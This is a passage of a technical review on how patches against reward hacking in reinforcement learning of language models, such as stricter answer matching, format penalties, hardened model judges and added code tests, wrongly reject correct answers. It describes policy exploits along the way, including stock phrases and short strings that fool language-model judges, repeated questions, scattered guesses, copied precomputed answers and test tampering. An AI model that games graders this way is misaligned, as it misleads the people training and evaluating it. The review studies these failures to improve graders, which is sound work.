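Repairs gave further evidence that the model did not always fail for lack of ability. In one task, adding one sentence to the description raised the number of successful attempts from zero to seven out of eight. In another, which the team left unrepaired during training, 30 of 40 attempts did what the description asked but received no reward. The only rewarded attempt did more than the description asked.

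Zhang and colleagues then trained the model on three sets of 512 tasks: the original sample, the same sample with never-solved tasks replaced by sometimes-solved ones, and a set of audited tasks matched to the original for difficulty. The gains are in percentage points over the untrained model, averaged over two benchmarks and three runs.

| Training set | Groups with mixed rewards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
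| Original tasks | 61.6% | 1.4 |
| Original tasks, never-solved ones replaced | 70.8% | 0.9 |
| Audited tasks | 65.9% | 3.9 |

The filter produced the most mixed groups but no detectable improvement over the original tasks, probably because it removed the flawed tasks that the model never solved and kept the ones it sometimes solved. The flawed tasks it never solved made up 11.1% of the groups in the original runs but only 0.9% of the mixed ones, so they had almost no influence on training. Those it sometimes solved made up 19.5% of the mixed groups. In these groups, the reward can depend on whether a fix happens to match a detail missing from the description.

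The gains varied considerably between runs, so the ranking of the first two sets is uncertain. The audited set's advantage is more convincing, but it has two possible causes. Its tests rejected fewer correct fixes, and the model could learn from its never-solved tasks, which supplied 6.9% of the mixed groups, compared with 2.6% for those in the original set.

### Training only on answers that are easy to check

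Teams can avoid many false negatives by choosing problems with simple answers. *Magistral* used a format filter to cut 699,000 problems to 501,000, partly to ensure that rules could check the answers. *MATH-Beyond* includes only problems with whole-number answers.

Xu and colleagues tested how well this kind of training transfers. They trained two models on 5,000 problems with easily checked answers, and separately on 5,000 from a collection where the rule-based grader often rejected correct answers. They then measured accuracy on HardVerify-Math, the 250-question benchmark with hard-to-grade answers, using language models as graders.

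| Training problems | Grader during training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Rules | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| Hard to check | Rules | 58.6% | 62.7% |
| Hard to check | Rules, plus a small model that overturns wrong rejections | 68.7% | 69.1% |

Even with a faulty grader, training on the hard-to-check problems led to better results on this test than training on the easy-to-check ones. On three other mathematics benchmarks, neither set had a consistent advantage. A team that used only those benchmarks would probably have missed the difference.

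These results don't isolate the effect of how easy an answer is to check. Half of the test questions came from the same large collection as the hard-to-check training problems, though the team avoided overlap. The two training sets may also have differed in difficulty and subject. The gap between the first two rows is only about 14 questions for one model and 17 for the other. Still, the results suggest that training a policy on the remaining problems cannot fully make up for losing the hard-to-check ones.

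### Losing the problems that lead to harder ones

A patch may also affect problems it grades correctly, if the policy needs to learn from other problems first. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the end of one of its branches. In the hard version, which had ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never found a correct path during training, so its reward stayed at zero and it did not learn. Three methods intended for rare rewards, which gave credit for intermediate steps or encouraged varied answers, also failed.

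When the researchers mixed in an equal number of puzzles with five branches of five nodes, the model learned the hard version too, without any change to the training algorithm. Much easier puzzles did not help. When the added puzzles had two branches of five nodes, for example, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering, which is useless when there are ten. A mixture of all the sizes worked, so the researchers recommend including every available level of difficulty instead of trying to guess the right one.

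A model trained only on the five-by-five puzzles solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten ones, so a policy can learn to solve a problem without ever being rewarded for it. A sound grader will eventually reward that ability, and the policy can then improve further, but if the grader rejects every correct answer, the problem will still look unsolved.

It also suggests that if a patch breaks the graders of medium-difficulty problems, a policy could fail to learn harder problems whose graders work perfectly. Prakash and Buvanesh did not test this, and they leave open whether their findings from one puzzle and one small model extend to mathematics or programming.

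### Before and after a patch

No published study appears to compare which problems a policy can learn from before and after an exploit patch. The nearest evidence comes from applying different graders to the same answers. Xu and colleagues did this when they compared a rule-based grader with more trusted judges. In Xin's data, about 2% of all groups lost their training signal under exact matching, compared with the most flexible rules.

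Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing a patch during training. They added tests to 143 of their audited tasks to catch wrong fixes that had passed, and kept a new test only if it accepted the reference fix and every other fix they had not labelled as wrong. Training rewards on these tasks were about 13 points lower than with the old tests. Regrading the fixes from the earlier runs with the new tests lowered their rewards by about as much, so the policy had hardly adapted to the new tests. Benchmark scores did not change detectably. These rewards are averages, so they do not show whether any task dropped to zero.

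The claim that exploit patches remove whole classes of problems from training is an inference from how errors cluster and how group-relative training works. A team could test it by regrading stored rollouts with the old and new graders and listing the problems whose groups go from mixed rewards to all zeros. Someone would still have to read the rollouts, because if only exploits had earned rewards on a problem, its dropping out means the patch worked.

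## Tightening output formats and answer-matching rules

A grader that checks final answers usually works in three stages. It extracts the answer from the response, normalises it into a standard form, and compares the result with the reference. If a response ends with "the angle is therefore 18.8°.", the grader extracts "18.8°.", may remove the full stop and the degree sign, and checks whether 18.8 equals the reference. A correct answer earns its reward only if it gets through all three stages, so small losses add up. If each stage loses 5% of the correct answers that reach it, the grader rejects about 14% of all correct answers.

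A patch can tighten any of these stages. The table lists typical patches, the exploits they block, and correct answers they may reject. The last three pairs of answers come from Xu and colleagues' catalogue of wrongly rejected answers.

| Stage | Patch | Exploit it blocks | Reference | Correct answer it may reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | Read only the contents of a box | Scattering guesses through the response | 1/2 | "The answer is 1/2", without a box |
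| Normalise | Stop deleting units | Giving the right number with the wrong unit | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Compare | Require the reference's written form | Repeating the question as the answer | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Compare | Narrow the numerical tolerance | Guessing a nearby value | 600/7 | 85.71 |

### Extraction

A rule that checks only one place, such as a box, blocks lists of guesses but misses correct answers written elsewhere. The choice of rule matters even without an exploit. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a widely used set of competition problems, by up to 10 percentage points.

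The later stages also have to handle the format that the patch demands. *Where the Verifier Fails* tests how three checkers handle correct answers in various wrappings. One of them, a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project, accepted none of 19,952 boxed answers, because it relies on another program to extract the answer from the box. This is by design, but a team that starts asking for boxes and forgets the other program would reject every answer. The default configuration of Math-Verify, a popular open-source library, accepted 75% of the boxed answers. None of the three checkers accepted more than half of the correct answers that followed the words "The answer is".

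### Penalties for a missing format

Some graders subtract a penalty for a wrong format instead of only withholding the reward. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward functions. The first gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no format requirement. The second gave −1 to any response that broke the required format, for example by leaving out the box. The team used GRPO to train base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been separately trained to follow instructions.

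With the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but later its accuracy fell and its responses became much shorter. With the correctness-only reward, Llama's average score on a set of mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0%, and Qwen's rose from 40.3% to 55.2%.

Zeng and colleagues explain that many base models cannot follow the format at first, so the penalty punishes correct attempts. Under the advantage formula, it can favor wrong answers over correct ones. Suppose a group of eight rollouts has two correct answers without a box, two wrong answers with a box, and four wrong answers without one. Under the correctness-only reward, the two correct answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Under the penalty, the two boxed wrong answers get a reward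 of 0 and the other six rollouts get −1, so the boxed wrong answers now get the +1.73 advantage and the correct answers get −0.58.

A grader that gave zero for a missing box would give all eight rollouts the same reward, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. The penalty teaches the policy to use boxes, but in groups like this one it does so by rewarding boxed wrong answers more than unboxed correct ones. Weak models produce many such groups because they rarely solve the problem and follow the format in the same response.

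This explanation doesn't account for Qwen's late decline, since a model that nearly always uses the box rarely incurs the penalty. Perhaps long responses sometimes ran out of space before they reached the box, and the penalty therefore discouraged long reasoning. The shorter responses are consistent with that but don't prove it.

The experiment covers only two models and a rather harsh penalty. It is good evidence against punishing a missing format, but weaker evidence against requiring one. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) required a format when training Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and had no such trouble. Its grader checked only the text between two answer tags, giving 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward or penalty for format. The prompt specified the tags, and the models were likely to use them even before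 training. The share of well-formatted responses rose rapidly once training began.

Several features of this recipe probably helped. The base models came from a family that follows instructions well, and a format error was penalized no more than a wrong answer. The team also sampled 64 responses per problem. If only 5% of a model's responses are both correct and well formatted, a set of eight has a 34% chance of containing at least one such response, and a set of 64 has a 96% chance. The team used PPO, which doesn't compare rollouts within a group but still needs some rewarded responses to learn from. Hu and colleagues also left out problems that their rules could not grade reliably, such as multiple-choice questions and proofs, so their success is weak evidence of how a strict format would affect training on those problems.

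The choice of format also matters. Qwen Pilot (2026), a group at Alibaba, trained Qwen2.5-32B to give its final answer after "Answer:" instead of in the box that the base model already used. The group reports that this change caused "significant syntactic friction" and that prompts closer to the model's earlier training led to more stable reasoning. A team that needs a strict format can first sample responses from the base model and pick a format that the model already produces.

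### Normalisation

Normalisation removes differences that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as extra spaces, alternative typesetting commands for the same fraction, or "N =" in front of the answer. But each rule discards information that some problems need. If a rule deletes all units, "12 metres" matches a reference of "12 centimetres". If an engineer fixes this by keeping units, the grader rejects "18.8" when the reference is "18.8°", even if the question asked for a number of degrees.

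A more careful patch would reject an answer only if it states a unit that conflicts with the reference, but the grader would still need to convert units. *From Accuracy to Robustness* gives the examples of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", and of 0.5π and 90°. The second pair is equal only if 0.5π is an angle in radians.

Some rules cannot be right for every problem. In many countries, "3,14" is the number 3.14, but it can also be a list of two solutions, 3 and 14. Similarly, (1, 2) may be a point or an interval. Ignoring the order of elements is right for a set of solutions but wrong for coordinates. In the catalogue by Xu and colleagues, the correct answers that a grader rejected include one with a decimal comma and one with a reordered list of solutions. A program given only two strings cannot determine which reading applies, so an engineer has to choose one or supply more information about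 the question.

Similarly, a normaliser that ignores words might accept a hedged answer such as "3 (or possibly 5)" by keeping only the first number. If the patched version requires the words to match, it fails on two pairs in the catalogue, rejecting "odd" when the reference is "Any odd number of participants" and "1 and 3" when the reference is "1,3".

### Comparison

Graders that don't require identical strings use algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal, or compute both values and accept a small difference.

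If a grader compares answers by value, a policy could answer "What is 17 × 23?" by repeating "17 × 23", which equals the correct answer, 391. Requiring the reference's written form would block this, but the grader would then reject many expressions that are just as good. In one catalogued pair, the reference is 2^(−2/3) and the model's answer is 1/∛4. In another, the answers differ only in the order of terms, (1 − p²)/3 and (−p² + 1)/3. A narrower fix could require the written form only when the reference is a whole number, which has few other natural forms.

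Numerical tolerance involves a similar trade-off. One checker tested in *Where the Verifier Fails* accepts a number if it is within 0.01% of the reference. When the reference was a whole number below 10,000, the checker rejected every answer that was off by one. At 10,000 and above, it accepted all such answers, because a difference of one was within 0.01%.

Suppose an engineer makes the tolerance a hundred times narrower. The checker now rejects off-by-one answers for reference answers up to a million. But it also rejects 85.71 for 600/7, a difference of about 0.005%, which the old tolerance allowed. Requiring exact equality only when the reference answer is a whole number would fix the off-by-one error without affecting rounded fractions.

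Whether a rounded answer is correct depends on the question. The catalogue counts 1.3% as correct when the reference is 1.27%, though some designers would disagree. Before tightening a tolerance, a team has to decide how much precision each problem requires, and ideally the prompt should state that precision.

### How much rule-based graders reject before any patch

Rule-based graders reject many correct answers even without an exploit patch. *From Accuracy to Robustness* tested three widely used such graders on responses to problems from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o labelled the responses as correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed closely with human judgements on a sample of 1,000.

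More than 99% of the answers the graders accepted were correct, but their recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, was much lower. Average recall in mathematics was 0.86 to 0.93, which matches the rejection rates of 7 to 14% given earlier. Recall fell to 0.78 on Skywork-OR1, a harder dataset. On general-science questions, Gupta and Joshi report a recall of 0.35 to 0.58, so even the best of these graders rejected about two in five correct answers.

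*From Accuracy to Robustness* attributes the higher false-negative rate with strong policies to the more complex problems that only strong models solve, whose answers are harder for rules to match. If this is right, a team that checks a patch on a weak model's answers will underestimate how many correct answers the patch rejects later in training.

In the audit described earlier, Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses, or about 87,000, were correct. They included only responses that contained a box, so nearly all of these errors arose in normalisation and comparison. A grader that requires a box also rejects correct answers without one, and the audit does not count those rejections.

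The audit started from about a million responses, so the grader accepted at most about 774,000. With 87,000 wrong rejections, its false-negative rate was at least about 10%, in line with the recall figures for mathematics.

The team then used a language model to sort the problems with wrong rejections by cause, into seven broad classes with 31 subdivisions. The most common cause was ordinary words in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting, such as spaces and delimiters, and then notation, such as intervals and inequalities. With so many causes, an engineer who adds rules one at a time will probably keep finding new exceptions. A stricter matching rule would also start rejecting answers for many of these same variations.

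### Proving a false negative without a judge

Both of these audits relied on language models to decide which answers were correct. *Where the Verifier Fails* avoids this by using metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering. The tester rewrites a reference answer, such as 1/2, without changing its meaning, for example by adding a space or using a different command for the same fraction. The grader then compares the rewrite with the original. The two are equal by construction, so a rejection must be a false negative.

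The same method can find false positives. If the rewrite changes the meaning, for instance by adding one to a number, the grader is wrong to accept it. This test exposed the off-by-one problem.

The proof shows that a rewrite is equal to the reference, but not that the reference is correct or that the grader's designer meant to accept that form. The author, Esther Xin, therefore listed the forms that each checker is said to handle and counted failures only on those. Xin says that matching forms to checkers was a judgement, and published the list so that others can contest it.

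The audit applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. The first column of figures below gives the share of equivalent rewrites that each checker accepted, counting only the forms it is supposed to handle. The second gives the same share without rewrites that change only whitespace or punctuation, and is calculated from the published counts.

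| Checker | All equivalent rewrites | Without whitespace and punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | about 95% |
| Exact, numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | about 79% |
| Math-Verify, default settings | 79.9% | about 97% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | about 62% |

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures under Math-Verify's default settings. Adding a full stop after 1/2 changed the verdict. A simple clean-up before comparing answers would prevent most of these errors.

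The second column shows how much the ranking depends on the choice of rewrites. At least half of the rewrites changed only whitespace or punctuation, and without these the default Math-Verify configuration moves from third place to first. Xin acknowledges that policies don't produce the forms in the same proportions as the audit. In a typical response, for example, the final full stop comes after the box, so extraction discards it. The audit is therefore more useful for finding the forms that a checker mishandles than for predicting how many rollouts a training run would lose.

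The choice of reference answers also affects the results. Sets and intervals make up only 0.1% of the answers in the source datasets, so Xin added 2,000 synthetic references to test them properly. On the original answers alone, acceptance ranges from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the string normaliser drops to second place.

The checker that combines three comparisons never rejected an equivalent rewrite. All its failures were crashes, in which it returned no verdict. It crashed on every rewrite of a set and every unreduced fraction, such as 12/36 for 1/3. If the training program turns a missing verdict into a reward of zero, a crash affects the policy the same way a rejection does. But crashes are easier for an engineer to find if the program logs them separately.

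The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs they both judged. A patch that appears to change only one library setting can therefore change a large share of verdicts, at least on inputs like these.

### Model judges made more conservative

A language model can use the question to decide whether two answers match, so many teams use one in place of rules or to recheck answers the rules reject. But a model judge can still reject more correct answers than rules do. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 MATH problems in which a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The judge's J was about 0.50, compared with 0.90 for the rules.

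Lenient judges are also easy to exploit. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run that collapsed because the policy learned to write only a stock opening phrase, which the judge accepted as a correct solution. Many other judges also accepted such phrases, or even a single punctuation mark.

To patch the problem, the team retrained a judge on 160,000 labelled examples plus 20,000 negative ones, each containing only the first sentence of a model's solution. These sentences usually restate the task and contain no answer. The retrained 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the trivial responses 0.1% of the time on average, compared with 1.1% for a judge trained from the same base model on only the original examples.

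Zhao and colleagues raise the concern that adding so many negative examples might make a judge reject too much, so they compared the two judges on ordinary responses. Agreement with human labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.90 for the retrained judge and 0.91 for the other. On a public benchmark for judges, the retrained one was slightly less accurate (94.5% against 95.0%), but it was more accurate on a harder version (84.4% against 82.5%).

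These results rule out a large loss of overall accuracy, but the team reports no separate false-negative rate for the main evaluation. Accuracy and the F1 score, which the team also reports, could stay almost the same even if the retrained judge rejected more correct answers and accepted fewer wrong ones. For example, on a test set with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, a judge that misjudges 5.55% of each has an accuracy and an average F1 score of 94.45%. A judge that rejects 11.1% of the correct answers and accepts no wrong ones has the same accuracy and an average F1 score of 94.43%.

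A judge trained on these labels could learn to reject short correct responses. The team marked every truncated solution as incorrect, but the first sentence of a solution to an easy problem may already contain the answer.

For mathematics, the same paper also recommends leaving the question out of the judge's prompt. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this reduced the share of trivial responses accepted from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, and from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of school problems. But the judge then sees only the response and the reference, so it lacks context that might show whether "18.8" means degrees. The main comparison gives only false-positive rates, so it is unclear whether the judge also rejects more correct answers. The paper warns that a judge often needs the question for general reasoning.

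In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched for short strings that make a judge accept a wrong answer, then trained judges to reject them. After this training, the share of test questions on which at least one unseen string got a wrong answer accepted fell from 98.3% to 0.4% for Qwen3-30B, and the judge still accepted 99.9% of correct answers.

That figure shows only that the judge still recognises the reference, because the correct answers in the training data were copies of the reference with some clutter in front, and the test used the same layout. It doesn't show that the judge accepts equivalent answers in another form, such as k < −5 for (−∞, −5). Li and colleagues acknowledge that the test resembles the training data, and consider a training experiment the more important check.

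Their results also include a case of over-tightening. When they trained Omni-Judge, a specialised mathematics judge, on only five of the strings, unseen strings fooled it on 1.25% of questions, the best result for that judge. But it accepted only 83.5% of correct answers, even in the familiar layout. When they trained it on ten strings chosen to cover more types of attack, unseen strings fooled it on 3.99% of questions, and it accepted 100% of correct answers. A team that looked only at blocked exploits would have chosen the five-string version, which rejected about one in six correct answers. Each version was trained only once, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

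The team trained a small policy on 500 MATH problems using the original and hardened Qwen3-30B judges, with ten runs for each judge. The hardened judge averaged 42 false positives per run, compared with 655 for the original. The policy trained with the hardened judge was also more accurate, at 19.0% versus 15.4%. The patch therefore helped overall, but a policy can improve even while its grader rejects many correct answers.

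The published averages are compatible with a very high false-negative rate. In the runs with the hardened judge, 87.9% of the rewarded responses were correct, so 42 false positives imply roughly 300 rewarded correct responses per run. If the 19.0% accuracy applies to all 8,000 responses in a run, about 1,500 were correct, and the judge rejected about four fifths of them. The true share may be much smaller, because the accuracy check counted a response as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it, and the team treats the result as only a rough comparison. Measuring the false-negative rate properly would require a more trusted judgement of the rejected responses.

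In the *Noise-corrected GRPO* experiments, as cited by Gupta and Joshi, AceMath-7B-RM scored mathematical solutions conservatively. It accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong responses were artificially corrupted solutions, which may be easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes, but this doesn't affect the 39.2% figure. The model's J is about 0.59, close to that of the grader in the earlier tables that rejects 40% of correct answers.

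## Adding tests and restrictions to code and agent tasks

In code tasks, the grader runs the policy's program instead of comparing strings, so differences in notation rarely matter. The grader can still reject a correct program, because the program must pass every test and each test adds a requirement.

Contest problems have the simplest graders. Each test pairs an input with an expected output, and the policy is rewarded if its program prints the right output for every input within time and memory limits. In tasks taken from real software projects, the policy must change existing code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the grader then runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the original code and should pass after the fix. The second already passes and must keep passing, which checks that the fix has not broken anything else.

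Small false-rejection rates add up across tests, as they do across the stages of an answer-matching grader. If each of 100 tests wrongly fails 0.1% of correct programs, independently of the others, the suite rejects about 9.5% of correct programs.

### Four ways to tighten a code grader

The most common response to an exploit is to add tests, usually for unusual inputs that a bogus program would get wrong. But a new test may use an input that breaks the task's rules, expect the wrong output, or accept only one of several valid outputs. Some model-written tests even reject the task's reference solution.

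A second response is to test how the agent did the work. The grader may require a certain function, an intermediate file, or a log showing that a step ran. This stops an agent from inventing a final report without doing the analysis, but it can also reject an agent that reached the right result another way, such as by merging two steps.

Engineers can also lock down the environment by removing files, network access, permissions or library functions. Any honest solution that needs one of these will fail, as with *Avalon-M1*'s ban on "unsafe" Rust. Protecting the tests can also make honest solutions fail. If the grader always uses its own copy of the tests, a policy gains nothing by tampering with them. But an honest policy may reorganise the code, update the tests to match, and then fail the original versions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes how the research group runs the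 benchmark, gives this as the reason for telling models not to modify the tests.

Finally, a team can leave the tests unchanged and withhold reward from rollouts that a detector flags as cheating, as the *Beam* engineers did. The detector may be a set of rules or another model. If it flags an honest solution by mistake, that solution gets no reward even though it passed every test.

### Narrow and wide tests

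The best-documented cases of tests that reject correct code come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a reported problem with the tests from the pull request (a set of changes a developer submits to a project) that solved it. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and filtering out those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

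Many unfair tests remained in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. The audit found that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had serious faults in the tests or description that made the tasks extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

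Of the audited tasks, 35.5% (49) had what OpenAI calls narrow tests, which enforced implementation details that a correct fix does not need. Another 18.8% (26) had wide tests, which checked for functionality that the description did not mention. Another 5.1% (7) had other faults.

The audit's example of a narrow test comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code and includes a tool for drawing diagrams of it. According to the task description, the tool ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The diagram should include them, for example as "a : String". The developer who solved the problem wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, although it doesn't appear in the description. If a policy gives its function a different name, the test file stops with an import error before running any tests, even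 if the policy's code produces the right diagram.

The example of a wide test comes from SymPy, an algebra library. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The description reports one fault, which is that the function does not return the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The original pull request fixed this and two other reported issues, and its tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

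Developers wrote these tests for ordinary pull requests, not to block exploits. They only needed to check their own code, so they had no reason to allow for other solutions. An engineer who patches a grader may also fail to allow for other solutions, because the easiest test to write checks for a visible difference between one bogus solution and one reference solution. That difference may be a detail such as a function name.

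The audit also covered only tasks that a model kept failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, which is a minimum because some of the other 362 tasks may be faulty too. Both percentages are shares of tasks, so they don't show what share of correct fixes the tests reject. A narrow test may reject nearly all of them or only a few.

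OpenAI recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then found similar faults in it. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents, with a human making the final judgement, found 200 of 731 tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers found 249. The company estimates that about 30% are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. That estimate includes tasks whose tests are too weak, so not all of the broken tasks reject correct work. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests.

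The later OpenAI audit also renamed narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts". The second name places the fault in the task description, which suggests keeping the test and telling the policy about the requirement. This repair also works for some narrow tests. If the Pylint description had asked for a function called `get_annotation`, the test would have been fair, though still stricter than necessary.

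### Contest tests that rejected almost everything

Several teams have deliberately strengthened test suites, which is closer to patching an exploit. In an early case, this went badly.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) introduced CodeContests, a collection of contest problems. Contest websites rarely publish their full tests, so the team made more by randomly altering existing inputs. Adding these tests and filtering out some problems with weak tests cut the estimated false-positive rate from 62% to 4%.

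Three years later, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, ran the tests on 1.72 million human submissions already labelled as correct or incorrect. For more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems, the tests accepted at most a tenth of the correct submissions and rejected at least nine tenths of the incorrect ones. In training on such a problem, almost every group of sampled answers would receive only zero rewards.

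Wang and colleagues identified two main causes. The first was invalid inputs. Suppose the task is to put jobs in order when some must come before others, and the problem's rules forbid circular requirements. A random change to an input may create a circular requirement, which leaves no valid order. The reference solution then prints something meaningless, and a correct program that prints something else fails. When the team wrote programs to check inputs against each problem's rules, only 67.1% of the generated tests passed.

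The second cause was a lack of programs to judge problems with several right answers. Even without a circle, the jobs may have many valid orders, and a string comparison accepts only the one the reference solution printed.

CodeContests+ replaced the tests with new ones that passed the input checks, and added judging programs for problems with multiple correct answers. Almost twice as many problems then had tests that accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of incorrect ones.

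### Measuring what stronger tests reject

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeContests-O*, compared several of these collections on a pool of about 11 million submissions. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on each collection with GRPO and measured the share of new contest problems each trained model solved in one attempt. The table includes three sizes of CodeContests+, averaging 25, 62 and 97 tests per problem. The J column is calculated from the two columns before it.

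| Tests | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 85.2% | 81.5% | 0.67 | 27.1% |
| CodeContests+, 25 tests | 85.7% | 86.0% | 0.72 | 26.5% |
| CodeContests+, 62 tests | 85.1% | 88.8% | 0.74 | 29.2% |
| CodeContests+, 97 tests | 83.8% | 89.4% | 0.73 | 29.6% |
| HardTests | 68.1% | 89.2% | 0.57 | 26.5% |
| CodeContests-O | 89.4% | 90.9% | 0.80 | 34.6% |

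Increasing the number of tests from 25 to 62 caught many more wrong programs and rejected few more correct ones. Increasing it from 62 to 97 caught only another 0.5% of wrong programs and rejected another 1.2% of correct ones, so J fell slightly. Extra tests of the same kind eventually catch few new mistakes, but each can still be faulty and reject correct programs.

HardTests and the largest version of CodeContests+ reject almost the same share of wrong programs, but HardTests accepts far fewer correct ones. The model trained on HardTests solved 3.1 points fewer problems. False negatives should lower performance in this way, but the two collections also contain different problems, which may explain part of the gap.

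CodeContests-O did best on every measure. A language model repeatedly revised its tests using feedback on which known correct programs they rejected and which wrong ones they accepted. Both error rates fell, so tests can catch more wrong programs without rejecting more correct ones. The results are probably somewhat inflated, though, because Cai and colleagues tuned the tests on submissions from the pool they used for the evaluation.

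The first row is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding. If 4,000 of 10,166 problems accept at most a tenth of correct submissions, the average across problems can't exceed about 65%, yet the table gives 85.2%. Cai and colleagues discarded submissions that failed the public example tests, and they may have been more lenient on problems with multiple valid answers. A test suite's false-negative rate is hard to interpret without knowing which solutions were tested and how their outputs were compared.

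The figures for HardTests differ even more. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the collection, compared the tests' verdicts with those of the official contest judges. The tests rejected between 3.5% and 8.3% of correct programs, depending on whether a person or one of three language models had written the program. Cai and colleagues found that HardTests rejected 32%. The two teams used different problems and programs, and each was comparing its own collection with rivals.

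He and colleagues also measured what each layer of tests added. They started with small inputs written by a language model, then added large random inputs and inputs designed to break slow or careless programs. From the first layer to the full suite, the share of correct programs accepted fell by only 0.6 to 1.9 points, while the share of accepted programs that were correct rose by 12 to 37 points. Two precautions probably limited the loss of correct programs. A test's expected output had to come from human-written solutions that agreed on more than 90% of inputs, and about a quarter of the problems had their own rule for comparing outputs.

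The full suite rejected a much larger share of correct programs than average in some groups. Among the smallest model's programs, it rejected 2% of the correct ones at the easiest difficulty level but about 25% at the third. The first layer alone rejected nearly as many at the third level, so the harder tests caused few of these rejections.

Tests for real software projects are harder to strengthen safely, because a fix can take many more forms. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write extra tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The model then rewrote each reference fix in many ways, some equivalent and some subtly wrong, and three models voted on which versions were equivalent. The model loosened tests that rejected an equivalent version and added another test when a wrong version passed.

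The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 fixes that had passed the original ones, or 19.8%. The leading system's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. Some of the rejected fixes were not clearly wrong. In one Django task, the new tests supply a database password that isn't a string, and 25 fixes fail because they don't convert it to one. Yu and colleagues regard the conversion as necessary, but their summary of the task doesn't mention non-string passwords, so an auditor might well call the test wide.

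The team then inspected the tests for every task by hand. Even after the automatic loosening, the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required behaviour specific to the reference fix. The team corrected these tests before calculating the results above. Such tasks made up 10.6% of the total, which the paper calls a false-negative rate, but the share of correct fixes that their tests rejected is unknown.

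After the correction, these 53 tasks still accounted for 501 of the 2,184 rejections, more than twice their share of the benchmark. They may be more prone to wrong fixes, or some over-specific checks may have remained. Two of the researchers studied 100 rejected fixes and classified the error in each, most often faulty logic or an incomplete repair. This suggests that most rejections were justified, but it isn't an independent estimate of how many were unjustified.

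*AetherCode* (2025), a contest benchmark, combined generated tests with expert editing until its tests accepted every correct solution the team had collected and rejected every incorrect one. This result doesn't show whether the tests would accept a correct program unlike any in the collection.

### Restrictions that cost almost nothing

Some restrictions stop most exploits without any visible loss of honest work. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The original environment imitated common practice and kept the grader's files next to the task's inputs. The models exploited some weakness in 6.5% of runs. Thaman then added four restrictions, first one at a time and then together.

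| Restriction | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes that change with each task | 5.2% |
| Checks that each step was really carried out | 4.4% |
| No access to files the task does not need | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the agent's environment, with protected files and a strict output format | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

With all four in place, the models completed 82.8% of tasks, compared with 83.2% before, a difference well within chance.

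The restrictions probably did little harm mainly because they removed things honest solutions never used. In one log-searching task, a model found a file of precomputed answers and copied them. Once Thaman removed the file, the same model solved the task honestly. By contrast, when Zhong and colleagues hardened their graphics-processor tasks, the patches blocked a function that the instructions demonstrated.

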